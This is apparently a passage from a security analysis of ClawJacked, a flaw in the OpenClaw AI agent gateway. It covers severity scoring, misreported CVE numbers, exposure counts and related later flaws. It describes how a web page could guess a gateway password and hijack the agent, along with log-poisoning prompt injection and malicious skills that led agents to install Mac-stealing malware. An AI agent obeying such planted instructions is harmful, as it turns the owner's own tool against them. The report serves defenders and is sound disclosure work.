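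The maintainers' wording is more useful to individual owners, who can use the four conditions to work out whether the attack could have succeeded on their computers. There is also a practical reason to save the strongest words for the worst flaws. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reports that the project published more than 200 advisories within three weeks of going viral. If the maintainers had described them all in Luz's terms, owners would have struggled to pick out the most serious.

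The risk in the maintainers' wording is that an owner with a weak password reads "conditional" and puts off the update.

### How CVSS works

Security databases usually rate severity from 0 to 10, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A score from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. Analysts answer a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and the standard converts their answers into a score.

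Some of the questions are about how hard the attack is, including whether the attacker can carry it out over a network, whether they need an account or other privileges first, and whether a user has to do something. The rest are about the damage, which CVSS divides into loss of confidentiality (the attacker reads things), integrity (the attacker changes things) and availability (the attacker stops things working).

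Version 4.0 of the standard, the successor to 3.1, has analysts assess more factors. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* explains that they mark one of these, "attack requirements", as present if the target has to be in a specific condition. In ClawJacked, that condition is presumably password login. Version 4.0 also splits user action into passive and active, according to Sophos, and rates damage to other systems separately.

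Databases normally show the base score, which covers only the flaw itself. Rapid7 (2023) warns against using it alone to judge risk, since it leaves out what attackers are currently doing and how a particular organisation has set up its software. The flaw had the same base score for an owner with a random token as for one whose password was "password1", but only the second was in danger from the published attack.

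### Why one flaw has four scores

The GitHub Advisory Database entry for ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) lists a score of 7.5 (high) under version 3.1 of the scoring standard and 5.7 (medium) under version 4.0. The difference comes from how the analysts answered the standard's questions, not from the newer version being more lenient. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.25* gives the flaw 7.5 under version 4.0, and GitLab published a score of 4.7 under version 3.1.

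| Entry | Attacker's access | Privileges needed | User action | Loss of confidentiality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, version 3.1 | Network | None | Required | High | 7.5 (high) |
| VulnCheck, version 4.0 | Network | None | Active | High | 7.5 (high) |
| GitHub Advisory Database, version 4.0 | Local | Low | None | None | 5.7 (medium) |
| GitLab, 3 March, version 3.1 | Local | Low | None | None | 4.7 (medium) |

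VulnCheck's answers fit the published accounts much better.

The attacker could be anywhere in the world and only had to get the owner to open a page, though the "local" rating has some logic because the gateway accepted connections only from its own computer. "Low" privileges would mean that the attacker already had an ordinary account, but Luz's attacker started without one and guessed the password as part of the attack.

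GitHub's version 4.0 entry lists the user interaction required as "none", which contradicts the maintainers' own text on the same page, where opening a malicious page is a condition. Luz also says the attack needs no user interaction, and CPO Magazine says "no user interaction whatsoever". VulnCheck's answer, "active", may overstate the user's role, because in version 4.0 it is meant for deliberate steps such as importing a file. "Passive" seems the best description of ClawJacked, since it covers ordinary use of a website that an attacker has tampered with.

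The claim that the flaw caused no loss of confidentiality is the hardest part of the rating to defend. Luz's team exchanged messages with the agent, and Luz writes that the same access would let an attacker read the gateway's settings and logs.

Two US agencies have also assessed the flaw. NIST, the standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, did its own version 3.1 analysis and gave the same answers as VulnCheck, but it has not published a version 4.0 score. NIST's analysts work from public information, so their agreement doesn't mean the flaw was tested again. The cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as "total" in a note on the official CVE record. It also marked the attack as not automatable and recorded no exploitation.

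### Which answers change the score most

Under version 3.1, anyone can work out how much each answer matters, because FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, publishes the formula. For a flaw whose damage stays within the program under attack, it is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × K × P × U,

rounded up to one decimal place. The first part measures damage and the second measures how easy the attack is.

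- C, I and A stand for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss and 0 for none.
- V is 0.85 for network access and 0.55 for local access.
- K is 0.44 for a complex attack and 0.77 for a simple one.
- P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no privileges and 0.62 if they need low ones.
- U is 0.85 if no user has to act and 0.62 if someone does.

With VulnCheck's answers, the damage part comes to 5.87 and the ease part to 1.62. They add up to 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. The next table starts from GitLab's answers of 3 March and changes them, one step at a time, to VulnCheck's.

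| Change | Score after the change |
|---|---|
| GitLab's answers of 3 March | 4.7 |
| Loss of confidentiality from none to high | 6.3 |
| Loss of availability from none to high | 7.0 |
| Access from local to network | 7.5 |
| Privileges from low to none, and user action from none to required | 7.5 |

About four-fifths of the gap between the high and low scores comes from the answers about damage. The disagreements over privileges and user action cancel out exactly, because each pair of answers gives the same product, 0.85 × 0.62. Luz was wrong to say that the attack needed no user action, but that mistake did little to widen the gap.

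A score above 7.5 could also be justified. VulnCheck and NIST both assumed that the damage stopped at OpenClaw itself, while Luz argues that it could spread to the owner's accounts and connected devices. Counting that as damage to other systems, with every other answer unchanged, raises the version 3.1 score to 8.3. But his team did not report demonstrating this on a connected device, so VulnCheck's more cautious answer is defensible.

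### GitHub's "moderate" and Oasis's "high"

The low answers probably came first. The advisory reached GitHub's public database on 3 March, and GitLab's entry from that day has no CVE number and scores the flaw 4.7. VulnCheck published its scores on 19 March. The next day, someone updated the GitHub Advisory Database entry. GitLab's entry under the CVE number was updated the same day and gives a score of 7.5. The most likely explanation is that GitHub adopted VulnCheck's version 3.1 score but kept its own older version 4.0 answers. It is unclear whether the maintainers or GitHub's reviewers chose those answers.

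GitHub's overall label for the flaw is still "moderate", its word for medium. But Luz wrote on 26 February that the OpenClaw team had classified it as high severity. Several news reports repeated this, though Luz is the only source for it. Both accounts could be true, since the maintainers may have told Oasis "high" while they were fixing the flaw, and they or GitHub's reviewers may have chosen a lower label later.

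The mixture has spread to other databases. The security company Kodem lists the flaw as "7.5 (Medium)", a combination that CVSS doesn't allow. A company that fixes high-severity flaws within days but leaves medium ones for the next routine update could treat ClawJacked either way, depending on whether its software reads the score or the label.

### The wrong CVE number

Several writers gave ClawJacked the number CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to a different flaw, in which OpenClaw could send its login token to an address taken from a link. The maintainers fixed that flaw in version 2026.1.29, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that the number became public on 1 February, more than three weeks before Luz published.

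ClawJacked had no CVE number when the first reports appeared, and Gooding's article helps explain why. VulnCheck had asked to take on 170 OpenClaw advisories that lacked CVE numbers, and had contacted two of the maintainers. One didn't respond, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." (A GHSA is an advisory with GitHub's own identifier.) MITRE, which helps run the CVE system, then objected that VulnCheck was claiming a whole project's flaws through a procedure meant for claiming individual ones. ClawJacked's CVE number became public nine days after Gooding's article.

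Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents* gives the wrong CVE number but the correct fixed version. Aviatrix, a network security company, also links ClawJacked to CVE-2026-25253 and its score of 8.8. Admin By Request comes closest to noticing the error, since it describes two separate flaws fixed a month apart, but it gives both the same number.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a research paper that proposes a way of classifying AI agents, makes the same mistake. It treats ClawJacked as CVE-2026-25253 and merges the two attacks, describing a web page that exploits the missing rate limit on localhost, as in ClawJacked, but steals login tokens, as in the earlier flaw. It cites Luz's post and The Hacker News. Neither gives that number, though The Hacker News lists seven CVE numbers for other OpenClaw flaws.

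It is unclear who made the mistake first. The two flaws are easy to confuse because both could let an attacker use a malicious web page to take over OpenClaw through a WebSocket. A writer who searched for a CVE number in the days after Luz's post would have found only the one for the older flaw.

For someone checking whether they are safe, this is the most dangerous error in the public record. Suppose an owner running version 2026.2.13 reads that ClawJacked is CVE-2026-25253. They look up the number, see that the flaw was fixed in version 2026.1.29, and conclude that they are protected, but their copy has all three of the weaknesses Luz described. A company that searched its scanner's results for the wrong number would make the same mistake.

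Using the wrong CVE number also misrepresents the threat. The CVSS 3.1 ratings for the two flaws differ only in attack complexity, which is low for the older flaw and high for ClawJacked, presumably because of the password. This accounts for their different scores of 8.8 and 7.5. The gap is far wider in EPSS, which forecasts the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The forecast was about 24% for CVE-2026-25253 in October 2026 and about 0.09% for CVE-2026-32025 in May.

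### The wrong version

The flaw was repaired in version 2026.2.25, the number given in the maintainers' advisory, Luz's post and the CVE record. Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, names 2026.2.26 as the repaired version, but near the end tells readers to install 2026.2.25 or later. PhoneWorld's *ClawJacked* also gives 2026.2.26.

The error may have come from the news site BleepingComputer. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw* cites BleepingComputer for the statement that version 2026.2.26 came out on 26 February. Version 2026.2.25 came out a day later than its number suggests, so a writer could easily have "corrected" the number to match the date.

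This mistake is almost harmless. Anyone who followed the advice and installed 2026.2.26 or later got the fix. At worst, someone who already had 2026.2.25 might think they were still vulnerable.

### The wrong kind of attack

Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking* opens by incorrectly calling ClawJacked an "indirect prompt injection attack". In such an attack, the attacker hides instructions in something the language model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. ClawJacked worked without the model reading anything. The article later lists the correct steps, in which a script guesses the gateway's password.

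The label may have come from coverage of other OpenClaw flaws in the same week. The Hacker News, for instance, covers ClawJacked together with a flaw that let outsiders write text into OpenClaw's log files. The agent sometimes reads those logs to troubleshoot, so an attacker could have used them for prompt injection. The maintainers fixed that flaw in version 2026.2.13, which was still vulnerable to ClawJacked.

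The confusion does not harm readers who only want to install the update, because Infosecurity Magazine gives the right version. But it could mislead someone trying to work out whether they were at risk before they updated. An owner who never let the agent read web pages or strangers' emails had good protection against indirect prompt injection, and could wrongly conclude that ClawJacked had never threatened them.

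## Who was exposed, and whether anyone was attacked

No one has published a count of the people ClawJacked put at risk, and none of the main accounts of the flaw names a victim. Internet scans in 2026 that found tens or even hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw gateways were measuring a different problem. A database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the flaw as "exploited in the wild", but the entry is probably wrong.

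### What the internet scans counted

Three scanning companies counted OpenClaw gateways in the weeks before Oasis published ClawJacked. Such companies send short requests to public internet addresses and record which ones respond as a particular program would.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 web pages with the title of OpenClaw's control page on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token, so a stranger could find those gateways but not use them.

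Bitsight ran a narrower search every day from 27 January to 8 February, checking only the gateway's default port. It found more than 30,000 gateways, as João Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. This is a running total, so it includes gateways that were online for only one day.

SecurityScorecard published the largest of the early counts on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports the count as 40,214 gateways at 28,663 internet addresses. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* adds that they were spread across 76 countries.

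Infosecurity Magazine puts the share of vulnerable gateways at 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts it at 35.4%. The lower figure may cover only gateways where an attacker could run code remotely, since Infosecurity Magazine counts 12,812 of those, or 32% of the total. Neither share measures exposure to ClawJacked, which affected every copy of OpenClaw in early February. The scans checked for flaws that were already public.

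The counts from late March differ by a factor of about eight, although both came from Censys data. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks found almost 500,000 in a live search during a conference interview, up from the 230,000 he said he had seen a week earlier, according to Claw Times' summary of a VentureBeat article. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 for 31 March.

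The lower number is easier to trust because CyberDesserts, a security blog, published the search terms behind it. The search included only services that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and scanned within about the previous two days. Claw Times gives no search terms for Maor's figure of about 500,000. A looser search could have included old records or counted one machine several times. Li and colleagues nevertheless repeated Maor's figure in August.

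Later counts are closer to the lower figure, with one exception. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gives totals for May from Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected devices. ZoomEye's total is almost three times Shodan's. The latest count comes from a Censys report covered in Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | What it counted | Total |
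|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages, by title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Distinct gateways on the default port, added up over 13 days | More than 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Exposed gateways | 40,214 |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard, in CyberDesserts | Exposed gateways, at the peak | 135,000 |
| Late March | Maor, in Claw Times | Results of a live Censys search | Almost 500,000 |
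| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Recently confirmed gateways on four ports | 63,070 |
| May | Cyera, from Shodan | Public-facing servers | About 65,000 |
| May | Cyera, from ZoomEye | Public-facing servers | About 180,000 |
| July | Censys, in Sabin | Exposed control panels | More than 54,000 |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March. This is possible, but the figure compares one company's peak with another company's later count. Censys's own totals rose from January to March and then fell slightly by July, though they also came from different searches. Bitsight's live counter offers some support for a later decline. The country shares in one undated copy of Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* imply about 95,800 gateways, while another copy, apparently a later one, implies about 70,200.

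### Why ClawJacked's targets were mostly elsewhere

A scan finds a gateway only if it accepts connections from the internet. ClawJacked also worked against gateways that accepted connections only from the computer they ran on. Every count in the table therefore leaves out gateways in the default set-up, which is the set-up Luz's team attacked.

Most of the gateways in the scans were also poor targets for ClawJacked. Cruz writes that people who wanted to reach their agent from anywhere most often rented a cloud server. About half of the gateways in the 31 March count were on servers belonging to three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. People rarely browse the web on a rented server, so they would seldom have opened a malicious page there. An attacker who found one of these gateways could try its login directly over the internet, without using ClawJacked.

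The two groups overlap a little. Someone who opened the gateway on their own laptop to every network would appear in the scans, and a web page in their browser could still reach the gateway through localhost.

Scans also miss a less obvious group: owners who reach a distant gateway through the encrypted tunnel that OpenClaw's developers recommend for remote access. The tunnel can make the gateway appear at localhost on the owner's laptop. While it is open, a page in the laptop's browser can try to connect to the gateway too. These owners were well protected from scanners but could still have been vulnerable to ClawJacked.

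So a falling count is not evidence that fewer people were at risk from the flaw. Suppose an owner read about the scans in mid-February and set the gateway on their home computer to listen only on localhost. The next count would have missed that gateway, but a web page could still have guessed its password until the owner installed version 2026.2.25.

Similarly, Sabin notes that the July figures do not establish that anyone could break into the machines. Hinton (2026) writes in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* that the Censys report includes the same caution.

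### What an estimate would need

The number of owners at risk on a given day was roughly

L × P × G × U,

where

- L is the number of installations that a browser in everyday use could reach through localhost
- P is the share of those that used a password instead of a token
- G is the share of those passwords that an attacker could guess in the time a page stays open
- U is the share of those owners who had not yet installed the repair.

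The number of OpenClaw agents an attacker could have taken over also depends on how many users opened a malicious page.

There is no good public figure for L, because the scans count mostly other machines. Download counts would be a poor substitute, since an owner who installed every update would be counted dozens of times.

P and G are also unknown. Tokens were the default, so passwords were probably in the minority. But Cruz found that the gateway set no minimum standard for either and accepted the single letter "a", so an owner could have set a token as weak as the worst password.

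The only evidence for U is indirect. Cruz saw the number of gateways running under the older name Moltbot rise even after the project was renamed OpenClaw, which suggests that some people were installing outdated copies. He could not find out why. Some of these old versions could also run without a login.

Other software gives a rough idea of how slowly people update. Like OpenClaw, n8n, a tool for automating work between services, has frequent releases and is installed by the people who use it. Hinton reports Censys's finding that the median n8n server on the internet was about four months behind the latest version. If OpenClaw owners were equally slow, half of all copies would still have had the ClawJacked flaw in late June.

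News of a serious flaw can prompt people to upgrade faster. Before October 2024, a median of 1.9% of the servers running Cleo's file-transfer software upgraded each month. After Cleo disclosed a critical flaw, the rate rose to 38.4%, and 63% had upgraded by January, after a second fix and reports of attacks. But companies with IT staff run most file-transfer servers. A developer with OpenClaw on a laptop might update sooner out of interest in the project, or forget it was running.

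The number of owners at risk before the flaw was fixed could plausibly have been 500 or 120,000, and nothing published rules out either figure. The lower estimate assumes 100,000 local installations, with 5% using passwords and 10% of those passwords guessable. The higher one assumes a million installations, with 30% using passwords and 40% of those guessable.

### The claim that attackers used the flaw

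The OECD's incident monitor collects news reports about harm from AI systems. Its entry on the flaw, *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents*, states that attackers exploited it to take control of agents, reach sensitive data and spread malware. The monitor lists this as an incident, meaning that harm happened, rather than a hazard, on the grounds that "malware campaigns exploiting this flaw have been documented".

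The OECD marks both passages as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the entry as its official view. The passages don't identify a victim, attacker, date or the malware. If someone had documented a campaign, at least one of these details should have been available.

CISA, however, marked "exploitation" as "none" in an assessment dated 20 March, which it added to the CVE record that VulnCheck had published on 19 March. In CISA's scheme, this means it knew of no attacks and no public proof of concept. Oasis had a working proof of concept, but had given the code to the maintainers.

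CISA also keeps a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, and it normally notes in the CVE record when it adds a flaw. The record as of 20 March has no such note. This is useful evidence against the OECD entry's account of campaigns in February or early March, but CISA completed its assessment about 20 hours after the CVE number became public. The assessment was a quick classification, not an investigation, and has no bearing on later attacks.

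The EPSS forecast of about 0.09% was also low. Exploit Intel, a site that tracks security flaws, places it at the 25.8th percentile, so roughly three-quarters of all scored flaws had a higher forecast. EPSS is less reliable for ClawJacked than for a flaw in an ordinary web server because the model learns from attacks that security companies have detected. ClawJacked's password guesses travelled between a browser and a gateway on the same machine, where a company's network sensors could not detect them.

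Luz reports no attack on a real user, and the maintainers mention none in their advisory, as copied in the GitHub Advisory Database. Both had good reason to disclose any attack they knew of, since owners would then have needed to check for intruders as well as update. But Luz wrote on the day of the fix and the maintainers at about the same time, so they could not have known how attackers used the information afterwards.

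### Where the OECD entry probably went wrong

The AI model that generated the monitor's text most likely mixed up ClawJacked with malware that other people were spreading through ClawHub, OpenClaw's market for add-ons. These add-ons, called skills, give the agent instructions for new tasks.

The Hacker News covered ClawJacked and malware campaigns on ClawHub in the same article. It says the flaw could have let a website take over an agent "if successfully exploited", but it reports the campaigns as real. A careless summary could easily have linked the campaigns to ClawJacked. Luz also mentions malicious skills in his post, but he takes care to separate them from his own discovery.

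The wording of the OECD entry is another clue. In an article on ClawJacked for the website Cyberwarzone, Reza Rafati warns that agents "can trigger actions across SaaS, cloud, and internal tools". (SaaS, or software as a service, means programs that people use over the internet.) The OECD entry uses the same words to describe harm that had supposedly happened. Rafati, however, was explaining in general terms why a flaw in an agent could be serious, in his opening paragraph, before he introduced ClawJacked.

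The monitor seems to have made this kind of mistake before. An entry from early February, the OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), contains the AI-generated statement that researchers had "confirmed active exploitation". The statement appears to refer to SecurityScorecard's findings, which linked 549 exposed gateways with earlier breach activity. That link doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard's vice-president for threat intelligence, Jeremy Turner, spoke of attackers who would want to target the gateways "if they aren't already". This error may not have started with the monitor, since Infosecurity Magazine also presented the 549 gateways as a sign that attacks were under way.

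The ClawJacked entry shouldn't count as separate evidence of an attack, because it summarizes news coverage, and the coverage it most resembles contains no mention of such an attack. The entry could still be true, since someone could have used the flaw without The Hacker News or CISA hearing of it.

### What attackers were doing to OpenClaw users

Attackers were interested in OpenClaw. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a honeypot, a decoy that records what intruders try, on the gateway's default port. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers tried to trick the language model with hidden instructions, while more skilled ones ignored the model and targeted the gateway's login and commands. The more skilled attackers evidently understood how the gateway worked, which makes it more plausible that some of them could also have built the ClawJacked attack from Luz's description.

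The probing continued into the spring. CyberDesserts reports that on 31 March GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, saw 9,993 addresses probing that port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use the same port, so not all of the probing was aimed at OpenClaw. All these attempts came over the internet, so a gateway that listened only on localhost would not have received them.

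The ClawHub malware did reach owners' computers, but by another route. In one campaign that The Hacker News describes, a harmless-looking skill contained instructions for the agent to install something the skill supposedly needed. The agent fetched further instructions from a website and carried them out if the language model decided to go ahead. This infected the computer with Atomic Stealer, which steals information from Macs. Another attacker left comments under legitimate skills, urging people to paste a command into their computer if the skill didn't work.

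Estimates of the number of malicious skills vary. The security company Straiker examined 3,505 skills and found at least 71 malicious ones, about 2%, while Luz, citing other researchers, puts the number at more than 1,000. In June, months after the ClawJacked fix, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more, including two that stole information from Macs.

An owner who confused the two threats could take the wrong precautions. Installing version 2026.2.25 stopped the ClawJacked attack but did not remove malicious skills. Someone who had never installed a skill was safe from that malware, but a web page could still have guessed their password.

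### Why missing reports are weak evidence

A ClawJacked attack left very little trace. The gateway did not log failed password guesses from localhost, so an owner could have faced 100,000 of them and found no record.

A successful attack left somewhat more evidence. The attacker's code registered as a new trusted device, so an owner who checked the list of paired devices might have noticed an unfamiliar one. Messages sent to the agent could also have appeared in its conversation history. But the attacker had administrator rights and could perhaps have removed some of these traces, and most owners had no reason to look for them.

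Even an owner who discovered that their data had been stolen might not have traced the theft to ClawJacked. If an attacker copied a key from the owner's Slack messages and used it weeks later, the incident would have looked like any other case of a leaked key.

The lack of reports is still better evidence against a large campaign than against a few isolated attacks. Suppose that each successful attack had a 5% chance of leading to a public report, independently of the others. The chance of hearing nothing after N attacks would be

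0.95^N.

If each attack independently had a 5% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports would be 95% after one attack, about 60% after ten, and 0.6% after 100. The 5% is a guess, and attacks by one careful group would not be independent. If the chance were 0.5% instead, there would be about a 61% chance that none of 100 attacks was reported.

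## Earlier and later flaws in the same gateway

Twenty-five days before Luz published ClawJacked, another security company publicly reported that the gateway accepted connections from any website. Over the next three months, the maintainers fixed several more flaws in how the gateway handles connections and logins.

The fix held up fairly well. None of the later flaws in the table below let a stranger's website connect directly to a gateway on localhost and guess its password, as Oasis had done. But the fix didn't fully cover gateways behind a trusted proxy, which went without a full origin check for another two weeks.

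| Fixed version | Flaw | Type | Main conditions | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.1.29 | CVE-2026-25253 | Theft of the login token | The owner opens a malicious link or page | 1 February |
| 2026.2.13 | Log poisoning | Strangers' text in the log | The attacker can reach the gateway, and a language model later reads the log | 17 February |
| 2026.2.22 | GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw | Weak rate limit for webhooks | The attacker can reach the webhook address | 3 March |
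| 2026.2.25 | ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) | Missing origin check, missing rate limit and silent pairing | The owner uses a guessable password and opens a malicious page | 26 February |
| 2026.3.11 | CVE-2026-32302 | Missing origin check | The gateway is behind a trusted proxy, and the owner opens a malicious page | 12 March |
| 2026.3.28 | CVE-2026-41399 | No cap on connections before login | The attacker can reach the gateway | 31 March |
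| 2026.3.31 | CVE-2026-41333 | Weak rate limit | The owner uses a weak shared password | 3 April |
| 2026.4.4 | CVE-2026-41913 | Weak rate limit | The login path can use Tailscale | 9 April |
| 2026.4.15 | CVE-2026-43585 | Old tokens still accepted | The attacker has a token that the owner has since replaced | 6 May |
| 2026.5.26 | CVE-2026-62220 | Weak rate limit | Less trusted callers can reach the affected feature | 17 July |

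### The January flaw

CVE-2026-25253 allowed a malicious link to make OpenClaw's control page send the owner's login token to an attacker. The company depthfirst, which sells software that looks for flaws in code, found the flaw with its scanner and described it in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). Several writers later used this CVE number for ClawJacked by mistake.

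A strong token did not protect against this flaw, because the attacker stole the token rather than guessing it. Ben, whose 48-character token kept him safe from ClawJacked in the earlier example, was still vulnerable.

The token alone would not have let an outsider reach a gateway that listened only on localhost. But the depthfirst researcher found that the gateway also accepted WebSocket connections from any website, so a page in the victim's browser could connect to it and log in with the stolen token. ClawJacked starts with this same weakness, which depthfirst described publicly on 1 February.

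The maintainers responded by making the control page ask the owner before it connects to a new gateway address. That protects the token but doesn't stop other websites from opening connections to localhost, and depthfirst mentions no change to the origin check. By late February the gateway did check the origin of its own control page and web chat. The developers may have added this partial check after depthfirst's report, or the researcher may have connected as a type of client that was already exempt. In either case, the developers left a gap in the check after a public warning about it.

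A complete check in January would have stopped the ClawJacked attack before the first guess. It would also have prevented a website from using a stolen token to get into a gateway on localhost. This is the best evidence that ClawJacked was more than one oversight, although the developers had less than four weeks to act on the warning, no full-time staff and a large number of other reports to handle.

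### Log poisoning

In version 2026.2.13, the maintainers fixed a different kind of flaw. According to Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), the security company that found it had installed OpenClaw on a spare Mac mini and set up an agent to help look for weaknesses in the software.

Before the fix, the gateway copied parts of some failed connection requests into its log without cleaning them or limiting their length. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-G27F-9QJV-22PM* (2026), an attacker who could reach the gateway did not need to log in. If a language model later read the log, the copied text could act as an indirect prompt injection.

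*OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the maintainers told owners "impact is limited" if they don't feed their logs to a language model or other automation. That is true but less reassuring than it sounds, since OpenClaw's own agent sometimes reads the logs. The flaw was still much milder than ClawJacked, because the attacker could only leave text in the logs and hope the model would find and follow it, while Oasis's code could give the agent orders directly.

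### The connections that the repair left unchecked

Steinberger's exemption for connections forwarded by a trusted proxy turned out to be a mistake. The maintainers removed the exemption in version 2026.3.11 and published CVE-2026-32302 about it on 12 March.

For the owners it affected, this flaw was worse than ClawJacked in one way, because the proxy had already logged the user in and the attacker had no gateway password to guess. According to OSV, the advisory calls the origin check "the missing boundary" between an untrusted website and a logged-in session. It also reports a successful test in which a page from an outside website requested administrator rights and then read the gateway's settings.

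The flaw scores 8.1 under CVSS version 3.1, compared with 7.5 for ClawJacked. The analysts rated the attack as simple because it involved no guessing, but they assumed it could not stop the gateway from working. If they had counted that kind of damage, as they did for ClawJacked, the score would be 8.8, the same as for the January flaw.

Far fewer people were exposed, though, because someone who had installed OpenClaw on a laptop with the default settings had no proxy. The exemption probably left proxy users no worse off than before, since the gateway had not checked the origin of those types of client until version 2026.2.25. The harm was that an owner could install the ClawJacked fix, read that the gateway now checked browser connections, and reasonably but wrongly believe that this included theirs.

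Proxies make it hard for the gateway to tell where a connection began. If a proxy runs on the same computer as the gateway, everything it forwards seems to come from localhost. The gateway now rejects a request that shows signs of forwarding unless the owner has listed the proxy as trusted. But some simple forwarding programs leave no such signs. According to OpenClaw's rate-limiting page, the gateway cannot tell them apart from ordinary local programs, and owners should not rely on these forwarders for remote access.

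### Rate limits that needed further repairs

The rate limits needed more fixes than the origin check. The developers had to decide which attempts to group together, which secrets to count them against and how to handle many arriving at once, and they got some of these decisions wrong.

The first such flaw predates the ClawJacked repair by a few days and affected webhook logins. According to OSV's *GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw* (2026), an attacker could make about twice as many guesses as the limit was meant to allow. This is minor compared with ClawJacked, where there was no limit.

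CVE-2026-41333 is much closer to ClawJacked, since it also helped an attacker guess a weak shared password. It affected every version up to 2026.3.28, including those with the ClawJacked fix. In GCVE's *GHSA-6P8R-6M93-557F* (2026), the maintainers assessed the flaw as real but narrow and of low severity, because "strong shared tokens remain non-bruteforceable". VulnCheck scored it 6.3, which is medium severity.

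The maintainers' reasoning is sound for owners with random tokens, which were the default, but not for someone with a password like Anna's. Even then, a stranger's website should still have failed the origin check before it could make any guesses, so the more likely attacker was someone who could reach the gateway over a network, or a program already on the computer. Steinberger had added the ClawJacked rate limit as a backup, but because the limit was faulty, protection against websites depended on the origin check.

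In early April the maintainers fixed another weak limit, CVE-2026-41913, which applied only to login paths that can use Tailscale. Its severity score is just 3.7 in OSV's *GHSA-25wv-8phj-8p7r* (2026).

A related flaw let an attacker shut the owner out of the gateway without guessing the password. The gateway did not limit how many connections could be open without logging in, so an outsider could use up its capacity, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32068* (2026). The gateway now allows at most 128 such connections from each network address.

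### Whether the repair caused CVE-2026-62220

The latest flaw in the table affects versions starting with the one that repaired ClawJacked. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-62220* (2026), it affects OpenClaw from version 2026.2.25 until 2026.5.26 and lets some callers get past the rate limit for logins that do not come from a browser. In version 2026.2.25, Steinberger added a second rate limiter for browsers. He may have broken the ordinary limiter while adding the new one, but the matching version number does not prove it.

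The published record doesn't establish this. The entry gives no cause and doesn't mention ClawJacked. OSV lists a different change from Steinberger's as the starting point in the code, but that seems to be derived from the version number, so it doesn't show which change introduced the flaw. Version 2026.2.25 contained many other changes, any of which could be responsible.

The starting version might also be less significant than it appears. If the flaw is a gap in a rate limit that the developers first added in that release, it could not have existed earlier, and owners lost no protection that they had before. Or the person who wrote the entry may not have tested earlier versions. Someone could settle the question by comparing the code just before and just after Steinberger's change and running the same test on both.

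Even if the repair caused this flaw, it would not have brought ClawJacked back, because the flaw concerns logins from outside a browser. The only harm listed in the record is that an attacker could use up the gateway's resources and make it less available. The flaw is scored 6.3, with no loss of confidentiality or integrity. But an attacker who can exceed a login limit could presumably also make extra password guesses, so the record may understate the danger to an owner with a weak password.

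The developers were still working on logins in the autumn. Releasebot's summary of version 2026.11.3, from 10 November, lists "bounded authentication" and better isolation of credentials among the improvements.

### A study of 470 advisories

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University counted 470 advisories against OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of the software at fault and by the attacker's technique. The gateway's WebSocket connections accounted for more advisories than any other part.

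| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's WebSocket connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels, such as Telegram and Slack | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for which commands the agent may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools that the agent can call | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that reaches the language model | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

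Of the 121 gateway advisories, seven were critical and 47 were high, so a little under half were serious by the usual labels.

The researchers' main conclusion was that OpenClaw's developers usually decided whom to trust separately each time the question came up, with no shared rule. Each decision could look reasonable on its own, but gaps appeared when an attacker moved from one part of the system to another.

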